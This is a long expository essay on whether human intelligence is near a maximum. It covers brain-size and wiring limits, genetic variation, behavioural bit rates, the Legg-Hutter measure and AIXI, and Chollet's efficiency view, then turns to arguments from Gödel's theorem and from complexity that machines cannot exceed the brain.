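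Hofman's numbers are probably the best anyone has for the claim that human brains are near a limit. Taken literally, they imply that processing could still increase by 25 to 50%, though nobody knows what a person with 50% more processing would be able to do. The quantity that peaks in his model is the volume of tissue outside the cortex, which he uses because he thinks a brain with too little of it would be worse at combining information. But nobody has measured intelligence at any point on the curve, and the part above the human brain is extrapolation. Hofman also grants that new structures could evolve, in which case the trends would no longer apply.

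### Faster signals and smaller neurons

A brain could also stay the same size and send its signals faster by thickening its axons. According to Fox, doubling an axon's width doubles the energy it uses but speeds up its pulses by only about 40%. By the same rule, signals ten times as fast would need axons 100 times as wide, which would use 100 times the energy and take up 10,000 times the cross-section. The extra tissue would push the brain's regions further apart, so signals would have further to travel.

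Evolution seems to have handled this trade-off well. *Segregation of the Brain into Gray and White Matter* shows mathematically that separating local wiring from long-distance wiring may be a natural result of minimising delay in a densely connected network. From the thickness of the fibres and the number of connections per neuron, the paper's theory also predicts a cortex about a millimetre thick, which is roughly what anatomists find. The brain's layout may therefore be close to the best one for keeping delays short with nerve fibre.

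Smaller neurons would shorten the distances between them and leave room for more neurons. Primate brains already have much of this advantage. When one rodent has twice the brain mass of another, it has only about 60% more neurons, because the neurons are larger too. In primates, twice the mass means about twice the neurons. A rodent with 86 billion neurons would need a brain weighing 45 kilograms.

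Noise stops neurons from shrinking further. A neuron makes its electrical pulses with ion channels, proteins that act as valves in the cell's membrane. The random motion of molecules can flip a single channel open or shut, so a neuron needs many channels to keep one error from mattering much, and a thinner axon has room for fewer. The neuroscientist Simon Laughlin and his collaborators calculated that in an axon 150 to 200 nanometres wide, one channel opening by accident can set off a false signal. The thinnest axons in the brain probably already send about six false signals a second, and slightly thinner ones would send more than a hundred.

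This is the firmest of the limits, because it follows from heat and the proteins cells have to work with. Even so, Laughlin told Fox that he doubts brain function as a whole has a hard limit, and he expects diminishing returns instead.

Some evidence also suggests that ordinary brains have room to improve without new materials. Fox describes brain-scan studies in which people with shorter paths between brain regions had higher IQs. Fox also describes a study of 29 people in which those whose brain regions communicated most directly and quickly had the best working memory. These are correlations, and 29 people is a small sample. If wiring does cause the difference, most people's brains are less well connected than human brains can be.

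### What other species show

Brain size is a poor guide to intelligence across species. A cow's brain is more than 100 times the size of a mouse's, but the cow isn't any smarter. Biologists have tried to correct for this by comparing the size of an animal's brain with the size they would expect for its body. On that measure humans score 7.5, bottlenose dolphins 5.3, monkeys up to 4.8 and oxen 0.5. The neurobiologist Gerhard Roth thinks a better predictor is the number of neurons in the cortex, combined with how fast they signal.

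Elephants fit his view fairly well. An elephant has about 257 billion neurons, three times as many as a human, but 97% of them are in the cerebellum, which helps coordinate movement. That leaves fewer than 8 billion for everything else, whereas the human cortex alone has about 16 billion. Whales fit less well, because Mortensen and colleagues estimated in 2014 that the long-finned pilot whale has about 37 billion neurons in its cortex, roughly twice the human number. Roth's second factor may explain this. He says in Scientific American's *The Limits of Intelligence*, an earlier version of Fox's article, that the neurons of whales and elephants are further apart and signal more slowly. Or pilot whales may be more intelligent than anyone has been able to test. Either way, we can't work out from a neuron count how far humans are from a maximum.

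Roth also points out that the brains of honeybees, octopuses, crows and mammals look nothing alike, yet the circuits they use for vision, smell, navigation and memory have the same basic arrangement. When separate lineages arrive at the same solution, there may be little left to improve. This is a reasonable argument about circuits, but it doesn't extend easily to whole brains. *Biology, geometry and information* notes that bird brains are much smaller and lighter than mammal brains and have a different structure, but are capable of comparable intelligence. Flying animals need light brains. Mammals had less reason to save weight, and apparently they didn't evolve the more compact design.

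### Why aren't we smarter already?

The psychologists Thomas Hills and Ralph Hertwig argued in 2011 that trade-offs explain why evolution has not produced more intelligence, useful as it is. In their view, people lack better memory or focus because more of either would have harmed something else. Drugs that sharpen attention, for example, often help up to a certain dose and then make performance worse, and improving one ability can damage another.

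Trade-offs like these are good evidence that the brain is hard to improve without making something else worse. But they are evidence only of a compromise that served our ancestors' survival and reproduction. A gene that made people far better at mathematics but slightly less likely to raise children would have died out. So even if evolution had perfected the brain, it would have maximized reproductive success in past environments, to which intelligence was one contributor among many.

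*How intelligent are we?*, a post on the blog Technically Exists, argues instead that humans are near the minimum intelligence needed to start a civilisation. Evolution took about 50 million years to get from rat-like animals to chimpanzees, and only about 5 million more to get to humans, with minor changes in brain structure. Farming began about 12,000 years ago, and civilisation has developed since then much faster than brains can evolve. If a less intelligent species had been able to start a civilisation, it would have done so, and its members would now be asking how intelligent they are. Humans should therefore be roughly at the minimum, and it would be a strange coincidence if that were also the highest intelligence possible.

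The timing weakens this argument. People with brains roughly as large as ours lived for about 200,000 years before anyone farmed. If intelligence had been all that was missing, farming should have begun soon after such brains evolved. It seems more likely that people also needed the right climate, denser populations or a stock of inherited knowledge, in which case the date of the first farms is weak evidence of how intelligent the first farmers were. The argument is still right that our success doesn't show we are near a maximum, because a species just past the threshold would have had the same success.

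A forum essay, *How Smart Are Humans?*, draws nearly the opposite lesson from the same history. It suggests that humans may be only moderately more intelligent than other primates, perhaps 1.5 times, and that language accounts for most of the difference in achievement because it lets people build on what others have learned. A step like that might happen only once, in which case machines would become "AI geniuses, but not AI gods". The evidence is thin, as the author more or less admits. Children who grew up without language, such as Genie, a girl who spent her first 13 years in isolation, had usually suffered severe neglect as well, so nobody can separate the effects of neglect from those of lacking language.

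A commenter replied that even if the essay is right, the advantage language gave humans might be repeatable. The commenter argued that human language passes on knowledge slowly and loses some of it, while a machine can copy everything it knows into another machine. The author accepted this, and said the disagreement was about whether machines would surpass humans through better thinking or through copying and speed.

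### The genetic argument

Differences in intelligence between people also raise doubts about the claim that humans are at the top. In *On the genetic architecture of intelligence and other quantitative traits* (2014), the physicist Stephen Hsu argues that gene variants people already carry could combine to produce someone as far beyond the mathematician John von Neumann in intelligence as he was beyond an ordinary person.

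The simplest version of his calculation goes like this. Suppose that $N$ independent variants affect intelligence, and that each one adds or subtracts the same amount $a$ with equal chance. The average total is zero. Each variant contributes $a^2$ to the variance, so the total has variance $Na^2$ and standard deviation $a\sqrt{N}$. Someone with every favourable variant has a total of $Na$, which in standard deviations is

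$$\frac{Na}{a\sqrt{N}} = \sqrt{N}$$

If there are 10,000 variants, a person with the favourable version of every one would be 100 standard deviations above average in intelligence. Hsu estimates that von Neumann was about 6 above. The chance of getting all 10,000 favourable variants at random is 1 in $2^{10{,}000}$, so it isn't surprising that nobody has them all.

Breeders have produced large shifts of this kind. After more than 100 generations of selecting maize for its oil content, the highest and lowest strains differ by about 32 times the original standard deviation. Wild chickens lay about one egg a month, while farm chickens lay almost one a day.

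The figure of 100 is much less certain than the idea behind it. Hsu got 10,000 by comparing the genomes of several thousand people and estimating that each standard deviation of difference in ability goes with about 40 extra genetic differences. The noise in that estimate was 50 to 100 differences, larger than the signal, and he treats the result mainly as a rough upper bound. The figure of 100 also depends on the assumption of equal chances. In one of Hsu's examples, each harmful variant has a frequency of 10%, so the average person has 1,000 of them, with a standard deviation of about 30, and removing them all gains about 33 standard deviations.

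The more serious problem is extrapolation. In that example nearly everyone has between 900 and 1,100 harmful variants, and within that range the effects may well simply add up. Hsu has decent evidence for this, including the success of additive models in cattle breeding. But the ideal genome has no harmful variants, which is far outside the range anyone has observed, and the effects needn't keep adding up that far. A hen, for example, needs about a day to form an egg, so no combination of egg-laying variants will make her lay ten a day. Intelligence could run into the brain's wiring or noise limits in the same way, and some of the variants that raise it might damage health once a person had thousands of them.

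It is also unclear what 100 standard deviations of intelligence would mean. Maize oil has a natural unit, the percentage of the kernel, but an IQ score only measures where a person stands relative to other people.

Still, even a fifth of the lower figure would be enough to exceed von Neumann. Unless the additive pattern breaks down almost immediately beyond the range seen in people so far, human genes allow for better thinkers than any who have lived.

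### Ten bits a second

Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate that human behaviour carries about 10 bits of information a second. A bit is the information in one choice between two equally likely options. An expert typist, for example, hits about 10 keys a second. English text is so predictable that each letter carries only about 1 bit, so the typist produces about 10 bits a second.

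Slow fingers can't be the whole explanation, because people also take in information slowly. In one contest, a player studied a scrambled Rubik's cube for about 5.5 seconds and then solved it blindfolded. A cube has about $2^{65}$ arrangements, so he took in 65 bits at about 12 bits a second. A champion who memorised the order of a pack of cards in 12.74 seconds took in about 18 bits a second. The light-sensing cells of one eye can transmit more than a billion bits a second. Zheng and Meister call the ratio between the two rates, about 100 million, perhaps the largest unexplained number in brain science. Their favoured clue is that early nervous systems had to steer the body towards one meal at a time, which didn't require following several lines of thought at once, and even chess grandmasters still consider possible moves one by one.

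The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei objected in The New York Times (2024) that the estimate leaves out the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk and recover from a trip. Including them would give "a vastly higher bit rate", he said, although he found the argument about conscious tasks "pretty airtight". The figure also depends on what one counts. According to *What Needs to be Known in Order to Perform a Meaningful Scientific Comparison* (2025), speech carries about 39 bits a second measured by its sounds and about 13 measured by its words. Zheng and Meister's own table includes values from about 5 to 50. These points do little to weaken a claim about orders of magnitude, as long as it is limited to deliberate behaviour.

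But bits per second don't measure intelligence. As *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains, the rate counts only distinctions that change the outcome of a task. Choosing one of 35 possible chess moves takes about 5 bits, whether the move is brilliant or terrible. A beginner who moves after 5 seconds produces about 1 bit a second, and a grandmaster who thinks for 3 minutes produces about 0.03. The figure is evidence that people act and take things in slowly, which makes it easy for a machine to be faster, but we can infer almost nothing from it about how good people's ideas are.

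### Machines without neurons

Most of these limits don't apply to machines. A data centre's size isn't limited by the birth canal, its energy doesn't come from foraging, and its designers can start again with new parts, which evolution never could. Two of the limits apply in a weaker form. Transistors, like axons, become unreliable when they are too small, but Fox puts the threshold at around 10 nanometres for transistors, compared with 150 to 200 for axons. Any large network also has more possible connections than it is practical to build, though distance slows a machine much less than a brain because light is so much faster than nerve signals.

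Zheng and Meister go further and say that machines will excel at every human task simply because their computing power keeps doubling, but more computation doesn't guarantee better thinking. *How Smart Are Humans?* raises the possibility that the brain's methods are already close to the best available for most mental tasks. If so, machines would gain from speed, memory and data, but they couldn't redesign themselves to be much cleverer on the same hardware.

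A commenter answered that evolution has had no time to tune the brain for mathematics or programming, which are very recent. His example from AI research was ReLU, a very simple function for the units of a neural network. A paper explained its advantages in 2000, but researchers ignored the paper for about a decade. By 2015, ReLU had become the dominant choice. The author replied that any thinker with limited computing power has to skim most of what it reads, and so will miss things that look obvious afterwards. That may be true, but it would still be surprising if brains that evolved for foraging and social life were nearly as good as possible at designing neural networks.

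## Whether intelligence has a theoretical maximum

The obstacles to a better brain come from cells, wiring and evolution. Someone could also argue that humans are near the limit of intelligence by working out how well any mind could possibly do and how close people already come. This argument requires a measure of intelligence that has a highest value.

### The Legg-Hutter score and AIXI

The AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed such a measure in 2007. They imagine an agent, which can be anything that acts, observes what happens and receives rewards. Its intelligence is its average success over all computable tasks, with simpler tasks weighted more. In symbols, the Legg-Hutter score of an agent $\pi$ is

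$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

$E$ is the set of all tasks that a computer program could produce, and $V_\mu^\pi$ is the total reward the agent can expect in task $\mu$, on a scale from 0 to 1. $K(\mu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the task. A task with a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit program has a weight of about one in a million. The weights add up to at most 1, so every score lies between 0 and 1.

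Suppose there were only two tasks, a simple one with weight 1/2 and a more complex one with weight 1/4. A specialist that earns 0.9 on the simple task and 0.1 on the complex one scores 0.475. A generalist that earns 0.6 and 0.8 scores 0.5, so it counts as slightly more intelligent even though it does worse on the task with the larger weight.

Hutter calls the agent with the highest possible score AIXI. It chooses each action in four steps:

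1. It finds every program that would have produced exactly what it has observed so far.
2. It gives each of these programs a probability, which halves with every extra bit of length.
3. For every possible plan, it calculates the average reward to expect over all these programs.
4. It takes the first action of the best plan, observes the result and starts again.

If AIXI has seen 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, the data fit both a short program that alternates forever and a longer one that prints those six digits and then only 0s. AIXI gives the shorter program more probability, so it expects a 1 next. Genewein and colleagues explain that AIXI also needs no separate instruction to explore, because trying an unknown lever has a high expected reward whenever the knowledge is likely to increase later rewards.

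No agent has a higher weighted average across tasks than AIXI, so intelligence on this measure has a maximum by definition. Other agents can still beat AIXI in particular tasks. For example, an agent that always goes right may do better in a world where the left-hand door is fatal.

No computer can reach this maximum. AIXI's first step requires determining which programs will eventually produce the next observation and which will run forever without doing so. Alan Turing proved that no program can determine this in every case. Suppose a program H could determine whether any given program eventually stops. Then someone could write a program D that runs H on D itself and does the opposite of what H predicts, running forever if H outputs "stops" and stopping if H outputs "runs forever". H would be wrong about D, so H cannot exist.

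Computable agents can approach AIXI's score but never reach it. If the brain is computable, as the physical Church-Turing thesis implies, it also falls short of the maximum, and some program scores higher than any human. This is an argument against the impossibility claim, but it ignores how much computation the program would need, which might be more than the universe can supply. Genewein and colleagues say that brute-force approximations of AIXI need very rapidly growing resources for only linear gains.

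### What critics object to in the measure

Genewein and colleagues, who include Legg and Hutter themselves, discuss several weaknesses. One is that the length of a program depends on the language it is written in. Defenders answer that any universal language can imitate any other with an interpreter of fixed length, so the difference in length is limited. But if the interpreter takes 100 bits, a task's weight can still change by a factor of $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$. One could choose a language in which the one-bit program "0" produces the game of chess and every other program begins with "1". Chess then has a weight of 1/2, and a machine that can only play chess gets a high score.

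Most computable tasks also have nothing to do with the world we live in. Someone could restrict the list to tasks people care about, but a strict restriction would invalidate many of the proofs about AIXI. AIXI also can't reason about itself or other agents like it, because it isn't computable and so isn't part of any world it considers. Genewein and colleagues say that a 2025 extension of the theory by Meulemans and others addresses this limitation.

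*Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*, a newsletter essay from Notes from the Circus, argues more broadly that nobody has shown that intelligence comes in amounts at all. It gives the example of comparing AI models to preschoolers, elementary pupils and high schoolers. Children pass through these stages, but the differences between them don't necessarily fall on a single scale.

These objections make it hard to take any particular score seriously, such as 0.7 for humans, but they don't remove the maximum. Whichever tasks and weights one picks, no agent can exceed a certain level of average success as long as the rewards are limited. How far below that level humans are is still an open question.

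### Hutter's question about humans

Hutter considers whether intelligence has a maximum in *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012). He starts with a world that consists only of tic-tac-toe, where the best strategy is easy to find and nobody can behave more intelligently than by following it. Chess also has a perfect strategy. In principle, a player could follow every line to the end of the game, mark each final position as a win, a draw or a loss, and work backwards to the best move. No player could do better, however intelligent. But the calculation is far too large to carry out, so real players can only get closer to the limit. Researchers solved checkers, a simpler game, in 2007.

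If life as a whole is like chess, intelligence has an upper limit and people might already be close to it. Hutter takes this seriously because people have often called behaviour irrational and later found it made sense once they knew what the person wanted. "Maybe we are already near-optimal goal achievers," he writes, and adds, "I doubt this, but cannot rule it out either."

His doubt comes from comparing species. Humans are more intelligent than dogs, dogs are more intelligent than worms, and the difference isn't just speed. He finds no good argument that the series should stop with us, even among biological minds, so he thinks it plausible that machines could be much more intelligent than we are. This is an extrapolation from three kinds of animal, which is some evidence but not a measurement.

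Hutter also argues that if minds near the maximum can differ only in speed and in the information they have, and if humans are not far below it, then people could understand such machines by recording what a society of them does and playing it back slowly. He considers this unlikely because he thinks humans are probably further below the maximum.

### Chollet's ball

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, defined intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency", the ratio of skill gained to experience used. By this definition, a system can be extremely skilled without being very intelligent. One of his examples is OpenAI Five, a program that played the computer game Dota 2. According to *Notes on 'On the Measure of Intelligence'* (2022), it needed 45,000 years of playing time, whereas professional players need less than ten. It beat human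 players at first, but within days some had learned to beat it by practising against it.

Chollet states the near-limit claim most directly in a later post, which Alex Towell quotes and criticises in *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*. Chollet writes, "Intelligence is a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound." He compares improving intelligence to making a ball rounder, where further gains are marginal once the ball is nearly a perfect sphere. He thinks people wrongly imagine intelligence as a tower that can always get taller.

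A simple example shows why a ratio like this has an optimum. Suppose exactly one of 1,024 genes causes a disease, and an experiment can show whether the cause is in any group of genes a biologist chooses. Testing one gene at a time may take 1,023 experiments, while testing half of the remaining genes each time takes 10. No method can guarantee an answer in nine, because nine yes-or-no results can distinguish only 512 cases. A biologist who needed 12 experiments would therefore be close to the optimum, and a superintelligence could save her only two.

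Chollet thinks humans are already close to the optimum, according to Towell, who paraphrases him on this point. Towell also reports Chollet's view that people can get most of a machine's other advantages, such as speed and perfect recall, through external tools.

The best evidence for this is how little data people need. *The sample efficiency black hole* estimates that a person hears and reads roughly 200 million tokens (words or pieces of words) by adulthood, while the leading AI models train on tens to hundreds of trillions, at least 50,000 times as many. A student might practise a textbook problem once or twice, but a common training method has the model attempt each task hundreds or thousands of times.

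The figure of 200 million tokens understates the human input, because a child also learns from sight, touch and movement, and starts with a brain shaped by evolution. The comparison also overlooks how much more a model learns, since it acquires far more facts and languages than any person. Even if we accept the comparison, it shows only that humans are more efficient than present machines, not that they are near the maximum possible efficiency.

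Towell also mentions ARC, a set of visual puzzles Chollet designed to test this kind of efficiency. People score about 85% on it, and Towell says machines score much lower, but AI systems have since passed 85% on the original version. These scores don't settle the matter, because the percentage of puzzles solved doesn't measure how much data the solver needed beforehand.

Nobody has measured how far humans are from the optimum, and it's hard to see how anyone could. The theoretical optimum for learning from data is the prediction method inside AIXI, which no computer can run. For the gene problem we can calculate that 10 is the best possible, but nobody can calculate the optimum for learning a language or founding a science.

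### Replies to Chollet

Towell accepts that people are near-optimal at learning from few examples, but denies that this makes them near-optimal in general. He cites the No Free Lunch theorem, according to which no method is best for all possible problems. The human method suits the problems our ancestors had, such as keeping track of a few allies or planning a few steps ahead.

The theorem supports Towell's argument less than he suggests. It applies when every possible problem counts equally, including a vast number with no pattern. If problems with simple patterns count for more, as they do in the Legg-Hutter score, some methods are better than others overall. Towell's point about ancestral problems does not depend on the theorem, since a method can be excellent for foraging and mediocre for chemistry.

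Towell's objection about memory is better. He says people can consciously relate only about seven items at a time, even with a notebook. The notebook can store 500 variables, but the reader still has to think about them a few at a time. Suppose a lamp lights when an odd number of its 20 switches are on, and every switch is set at random. Someone who sees only 19 of the switches learns nothing about whether the lamp is lit, because the pattern exists only in all 20 together. Towell's real example is AlphaFold, the AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, in which thousands of parts affect one another at once.

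Towell overstates the limit when he says people can't find such patterns even with perfect notes. A person can find the rule for the lamp by counting switches, and with enough paper and time could carry out any program by hand. But that might take millions of years, which is too long for anyone who wants to design a drug.

A more basic reply is that Chollet's ratio differs from the ability to reach goals. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) describes the ratio as capability per unit of input, where the input can include data, built-in knowledge and computation. A machine as efficient as a person but with a million times the input should be far more capable. Chollet himself treats speed and memory as separate from intelligence. So even if he is right that the ratio has a maximum, a machine could still outperform people by a wide margin at most tasks.

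### When a marginal gain isn't marginal

Improvements near the optimum must be small, but they can have large effects. Suppose a project has 1,000 steps and one mistake ruins it. A worker who gets each step right 99% of the time finishes about one project in 23,000. If that accuracy rises to 99.9%, a gain of less than one percentage point, the worker finishes more than one in three.

Hutter similarly argues that in a society of agents that all score close to AIXI, one that beats the others by a tiny amount might take nearly everything, as a sprinter can win by a fraction of a second. He admits that the analogy is weak, since it assumes a winner-take-all contest.

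Ord explains why the argument over diminishing returns is so hard to settle. Even if everyone agreed on which of two systems was more intelligent, they would still have to decide how to put numbers on the difference. As a system becomes more reliable, the share of answers it gets right approaches 100% in smaller and smaller steps, while the average time between its mistakes grows towards infinity. Hutter shows the same thing with a formula. If $I$ is a score that can't exceed 1, then $1/(1-I)$ has no upper limit.

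So the claim that "any improvement is marginal" depends on the scale used to measure intelligence as much as on the minds being measured. I think the sensible response is to ask what the improvement would let a system do, which means looking at particular goals and the obstacles to reaching them.

### Limits that bind any mind

Genewein and colleagues list limits that no superintelligence could escape. Some are physical, such as the speed of light, and the others come from logic, mathematics and the need for information.

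Logic sets the strictest limits on intelligence. No program can always tell whether another program will stop, so no computable mind can either. Gödel's incompleteness theorem adds that any consistent system of rules strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved. But Yampolskiy points out that a machine can be superintelligent without solving unsolvable problems, since there are plenty of solvable ones at every level of difficulty.

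Other problems are solvable but take too long. For example, 100 yes-or-no decisions that have to satisfy a complicated set of rules have $2^{100}$ possible combinations, or about $10^{30}$. A computer that checked a billion billion of them a second would need about 40,000 years, and one 1,000 times faster could handle only 10 more decisions in the same time. Mathematicians suspect, but haven't proved, that no shortcut works for every problem of this kind. Yampolskiy suggests that quantum computers avoid most such limits, but this is too optimistic because the best general quantum search would still need about $2^{50}$ steps here. In practice, many problems of this kind have patterns that can be exploited, or an approximate answer is good enough. Walsh (2016), in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, grants this but expects that some problems will be too hard for even a superhuman mind to approximate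 well.

Chaos limits prediction in a different way. In a chaotic system, such as the weather, small errors grow until they swamp the forecast. Suppose a forecaster knows today's temperatures to within 0.001 degrees and the error doubles every two days. After 20 days it has doubled ten times and is about 1 degree. After 26 days it is about 8 degrees, and the forecast is useless. If $\varepsilon$ is the error at the start, $\Delta$ the largest error one can tolerate and $\tau$ the doubling time, the forecast lasts for

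$$T = \tau \log_2 \frac{\Delta}{\varepsilon}$$

Thermometers a thousand times more accurate would extend the forecast by only another 20 days. More intelligence wouldn't extend it at all, because the example already assumes a perfect model of the weather. But more intelligence might still help someone choose a goal that doesn't require the forecast. For example, a pilot doesn't need to predict every gust over the Atlantic as long as she can correct her course when one arrives.

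Missing data can also stop a perfect reasoner. If two theories make the same predictions about everything observed so far, thinking harder won't show which is right, although one may be simpler. Someone has to run an experiment for which the theories predict different results, and that takes time. If each experiment in the gene example takes a month, the biologist who halves the list each time needs ten months.

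But she could find the gene faster by numbering the genes in binary, with ten digits each, and running all ten experiments at once. One experiment tests every gene whose first digit is 1, another tests every gene whose second digit is 1, and so on. Together, the ten results give the number of the gene responsible after one month. The earlier plan already used the fewest possible experiments, but this one is ten times faster. No plan can take less than a month unless someone finds a quicker experiment. Most of these limits are probably like this in practice. They are real, but a mind can be at the limit in one respect and still have a lot of room to improve in another.

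### Limits on intelligence and limits on achievement

In tic-tac-toe, no move is better than the one a good player finds, which is a limit on intelligence itself. In the weather example, even the best possible forecaster fails, which is a limit on what intelligence can achieve. The Legg-Hutter score is based only on rewards, so it doesn't show whether an agent lost points because it chose badly or because no agent could have won.

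Ord's list of places where machine intelligence might stop growing helps to keep them apart. He names six:

- Intelligence itself. Even a perfect reasoner has to run experiments, can lose an unbalanced game and can't predict every chaotic system or every opponent.
- Resources. The solar system has one star out of 200 billion in the galaxy, and expanding beyond it would be slow.
- The type of hardware. The best possible silicon chip may be far below what physics allows.
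- The type of algorithm. The best possible neural network may be far below the best program for the same amount of computation.
- Training data. Much of what people know is hard to put into words, so the available data leaves it out.
- The starting point. Improvement may stall early because of flaws in the AI that began it.

Only the entry on intelligence itself applies to every mind, and nearly everything Ord puts under it is a limit on achievement. The other five concern a particular machine or a particular time. Any of them could stop AI below human level or far above it, and we wouldn't learn from either outcome whether the brain is close to the best possible thinker.

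Walsh's arguments need the same care. His target is the idea that machines will redesign themselves in a runaway explosion of intelligence. He doesn't claim that humans are at the top, and in 2016 he expected superhuman AI within 30 or 40 years. One of his arguments concerns diminishing returns. If a system of intelligence 1 first gains 1/2, then 1/4, then 1/8, it can improve forever and never get past 2. Yampolskiy replies that diminishing gains can also add up without limit, as they do in the series

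$$1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{3} + \tfrac{1}{4} + \cdots$$

Both are right about the mathematics, but Yampolskiy's series grows extremely slowly. It takes 12,367 terms to pass 10 and about 272 million to pass 20, so an AI that improved this way would have no ceiling but would hardly produce an intelligence explosion. Nobody can tell from a few early improvements which pattern a real system follows.

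Walsh also argues that intelligence may have limits we haven't discovered. He says there is no reason to suppose that humans are at or close to such a limit, but little reason to think it must be far above us. Yampolskiy answers that the limits may be so distant that they never matter, a possibility Walsh has already allowed for.

Recent experience doesn't settle the matter either. In Noahpinion's *What will more intelligence actually do for us?*, the economics writer Noah Smith says that machines are now smarter than people, and mentions an AI that disproved the Jacobian conjecture, an 87-year-old problem in mathematics. Yet people still drive to work and collect their pay much as before, and productivity growth is decent but not amazing. Some commentators blame bottlenecks such as governance, while others suspect that intelligence itself has diminishing returns. Both would produce the same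 statistics for now. Diminishing economic returns would limit what intelligence achieves, but machines could still keep getting better at mathematics.

### Would machines stop at human level?

Genewein and colleagues conclude that AI is unlikely to plateau at or near human intelligence. One reason is that better computers let AI run faster, use more memory and run in more copies, while brains don't get these gains. Another is that the Legg-Hutter intelligence score is continuous, human level is not a special point on it, and known algorithms can in principle keep scoring higher with more computation. They expect the level at which AI stops improving to depend on how far computation can grow and how quickly its returns diminish.

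The theory also gives them some hope for present methods. A system that predicts text well has to find the regularities in it, so training on huge amounts of text can count as a rough but feasible version of AIXI's prediction step. Adding planning would supply the rest of AIXI. They call these arguments "neither complete nor conclusive", and they admit that modern AI has drawn little on the theory of AIXI.

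They conclude that a plateau is unlikely "at least" when one considers collectives of AI systems, a qualification that makes the conclusion much easier to defend. They estimate that effective computation, which combines better chips, more spending and better algorithms, grows about tenfold a year. If that continued for three years while every individual system stayed at human level, a developer could run 1,000 times as many of them, and the collective might keep improving even though its individual members had plateaued.

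The near-limit claim is about individual minds, so it is compatible with all of this. Hutter also doubts that adding individuals is enough to make a group more intelligent. Ant colonies and beehives seem more intelligent than single insects, but he sees no clear sign that decisions get better as more individuals take part. Whether 1,000 human-level machines would be much more capable together than one alone depends on how well they coordinate, which Genewein and colleagues say is still poorly understood.

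## Arguments that no machine can exceed the brain

Someone can doubt that human intelligence is near a maximum and still think that machines will never exceed it. They might argue that brains do something computers can't, that engineers have no workable way to reproduce what brains do, or that "exceeding" human intelligence has no meaning.

### Gödel's theorem and the brain

The philosopher John Lucas argued in *Minds, Machines and Gödel* (1961) that Gödel's incompleteness theorem shows minds are not machines. Imagine a computer that proves theorems of arithmetic by fixed rules, and suppose the rules never lead to a false result. Gödel showed how to write a sentence of arithmetic, G, that amounts to "these rules do not prove G". Lucas's argument then runs like this:

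1. If the computer proved G, G would be false. The rules never lead to a false result, so the computer doesn't prove G.
2. That is what G says, so G is true.
3. A mathematician can follow this reasoning, and so knows something the computer can't prove.
4. Every such computer has a sentence like G. Adding G to the rules only creates new rules with a new sentence. So the mathematician isn't equivalent to any computer.

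The physicist Roger Penrose developed the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). Mathematicians make mistakes, so he considered only the results they would stand by after correcting their errors. If a program produced exactly those results, and mathematicians knew that it did, they would trust its rules and therefore accept its G, which the program can't produce. Penrose concluded that mathematical insight is not computation.

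Most logicians and philosophers who have written about the argument reject it, usually because of step 3. The mathematician knows that G is true only if she knows that the rules are consistent. She may be confident of this for a short list of rules, but a program equivalent to a human mind would be too complicated for her to check. She can see only that *if* the rules are consistent, then G is true, and the computer can prove that as well. Hilary Putnam made this point in 1960, before Lucas's paper came out. Gödel's own conclusion was weaker than Lucas's. He thought that either the mind surpasses every finite machine or there are mathematical problems that no human could ever solve.

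There are sentences like G for people too. In 1962 the philosopher C. H. Whiteley gave the example "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence". If Lucas asserts it, he contradicts himself. Everyone else can see that it is true and say so, but this doesn't make them more intelligent than Lucas.

If Penrose is right about insight, the brain must use some physical process that no computer can simulate. He proposed that gravity causes quantum superpositions (states that combine several configurations at once) to collapse in a non-computable way. He and the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff proposed that this happens in microtubules, tiny protein tubes inside cells. Tegmark calculated in 2000 that a microtubule's surroundings would destroy a superposition in about $10^{-13}$ seconds, while neurons work over milliseconds, ten billion times longer. Hameroff and two colleagues recalculated the figure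 as $10^{-5}$ to $10^{-4}$ seconds, which is still at least ten times too short without further protection. No experiment has shown a brain doing anything non-computable.

But even if Penrose is right about both mathematics and physics, his argument applies only to computers. The process he proposes is physical, so a larger brain might have more of it, and engineers might learn to build devices that use it. A computer could also outperform people at most tasks without matching human insight. For example, it could fail to prove its own Gödel sentence and still prove more useful theorems in a day than a mathematician does in a lifetime.

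### Are minds too complex to model?

In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2023), the AI entrepreneur Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith argue that mathematics itself prevents machines from reaching human intelligence. Their argument has three premises:

- The only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to write software that emulates the human brain and nervous system.
- Such software needs a mathematical model that predicts what the system will do.
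- The brain is a complex system, and nobody can make a predictive mathematical model of a complex system.

Landgrebe and Smith conclude that no machine can match human intelligence, let alone exceed it. In a complex system, as they define it, behaviour depends on much more than the last step or two, and averaging over many cases loses information that matters. For example, a person's answer to "are you coming tonight?" may depend on a quarrel ten years ago. They say that any approximate model of such a system will drift away from it exponentially fast. They also argue that past conversations aren't a representative sample of future ones, so no amount of text is adequate for training a machine to converse.

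William Rapaport, a computer scientist and Smith's colleague at the University at Buffalo, replies to each premise in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2023). He separates two meanings of "cannot". It may be true that no known method can model a complex system, but the argument requires that no method ever could. Landgrebe and Smith compare human-level AI to a perpetual motion machine, but the laws of physics rule out perpetual motion, and they have no comparable law or proof against human-level AI. They accept that mathematicians will discover new kinds of model, but say that modelling a complex system would take a bigger advance than the invention of calculus, and that physicists like Feynman and Heisenberg thought such an advance impossible. Rapaport answers that citing these physicists is only an appeal to authority.

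His better objection is that the machine doesn't need a perfect model. A balloonist can fly without calculating the path of every atom in the balloon, and those details would only distract her. Landgrebe and Smith want self-driving cars to be as reliable as a mathematical proof, but human drivers have never been that reliable. They also count steam engines and computers among the complex systems, even though engineers built both.

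If someone simulated a particular brain and left out a tiny detail, the exponential drift would soon have the simulated person thinking different thoughts from the real one, but not necessarily worse thoughts. An extra hour of sleep would also have changed the real person's day. Perfect prediction is necessary to forecast what one individual will say next Tuesday, but not to build something that reasons as well as she does.

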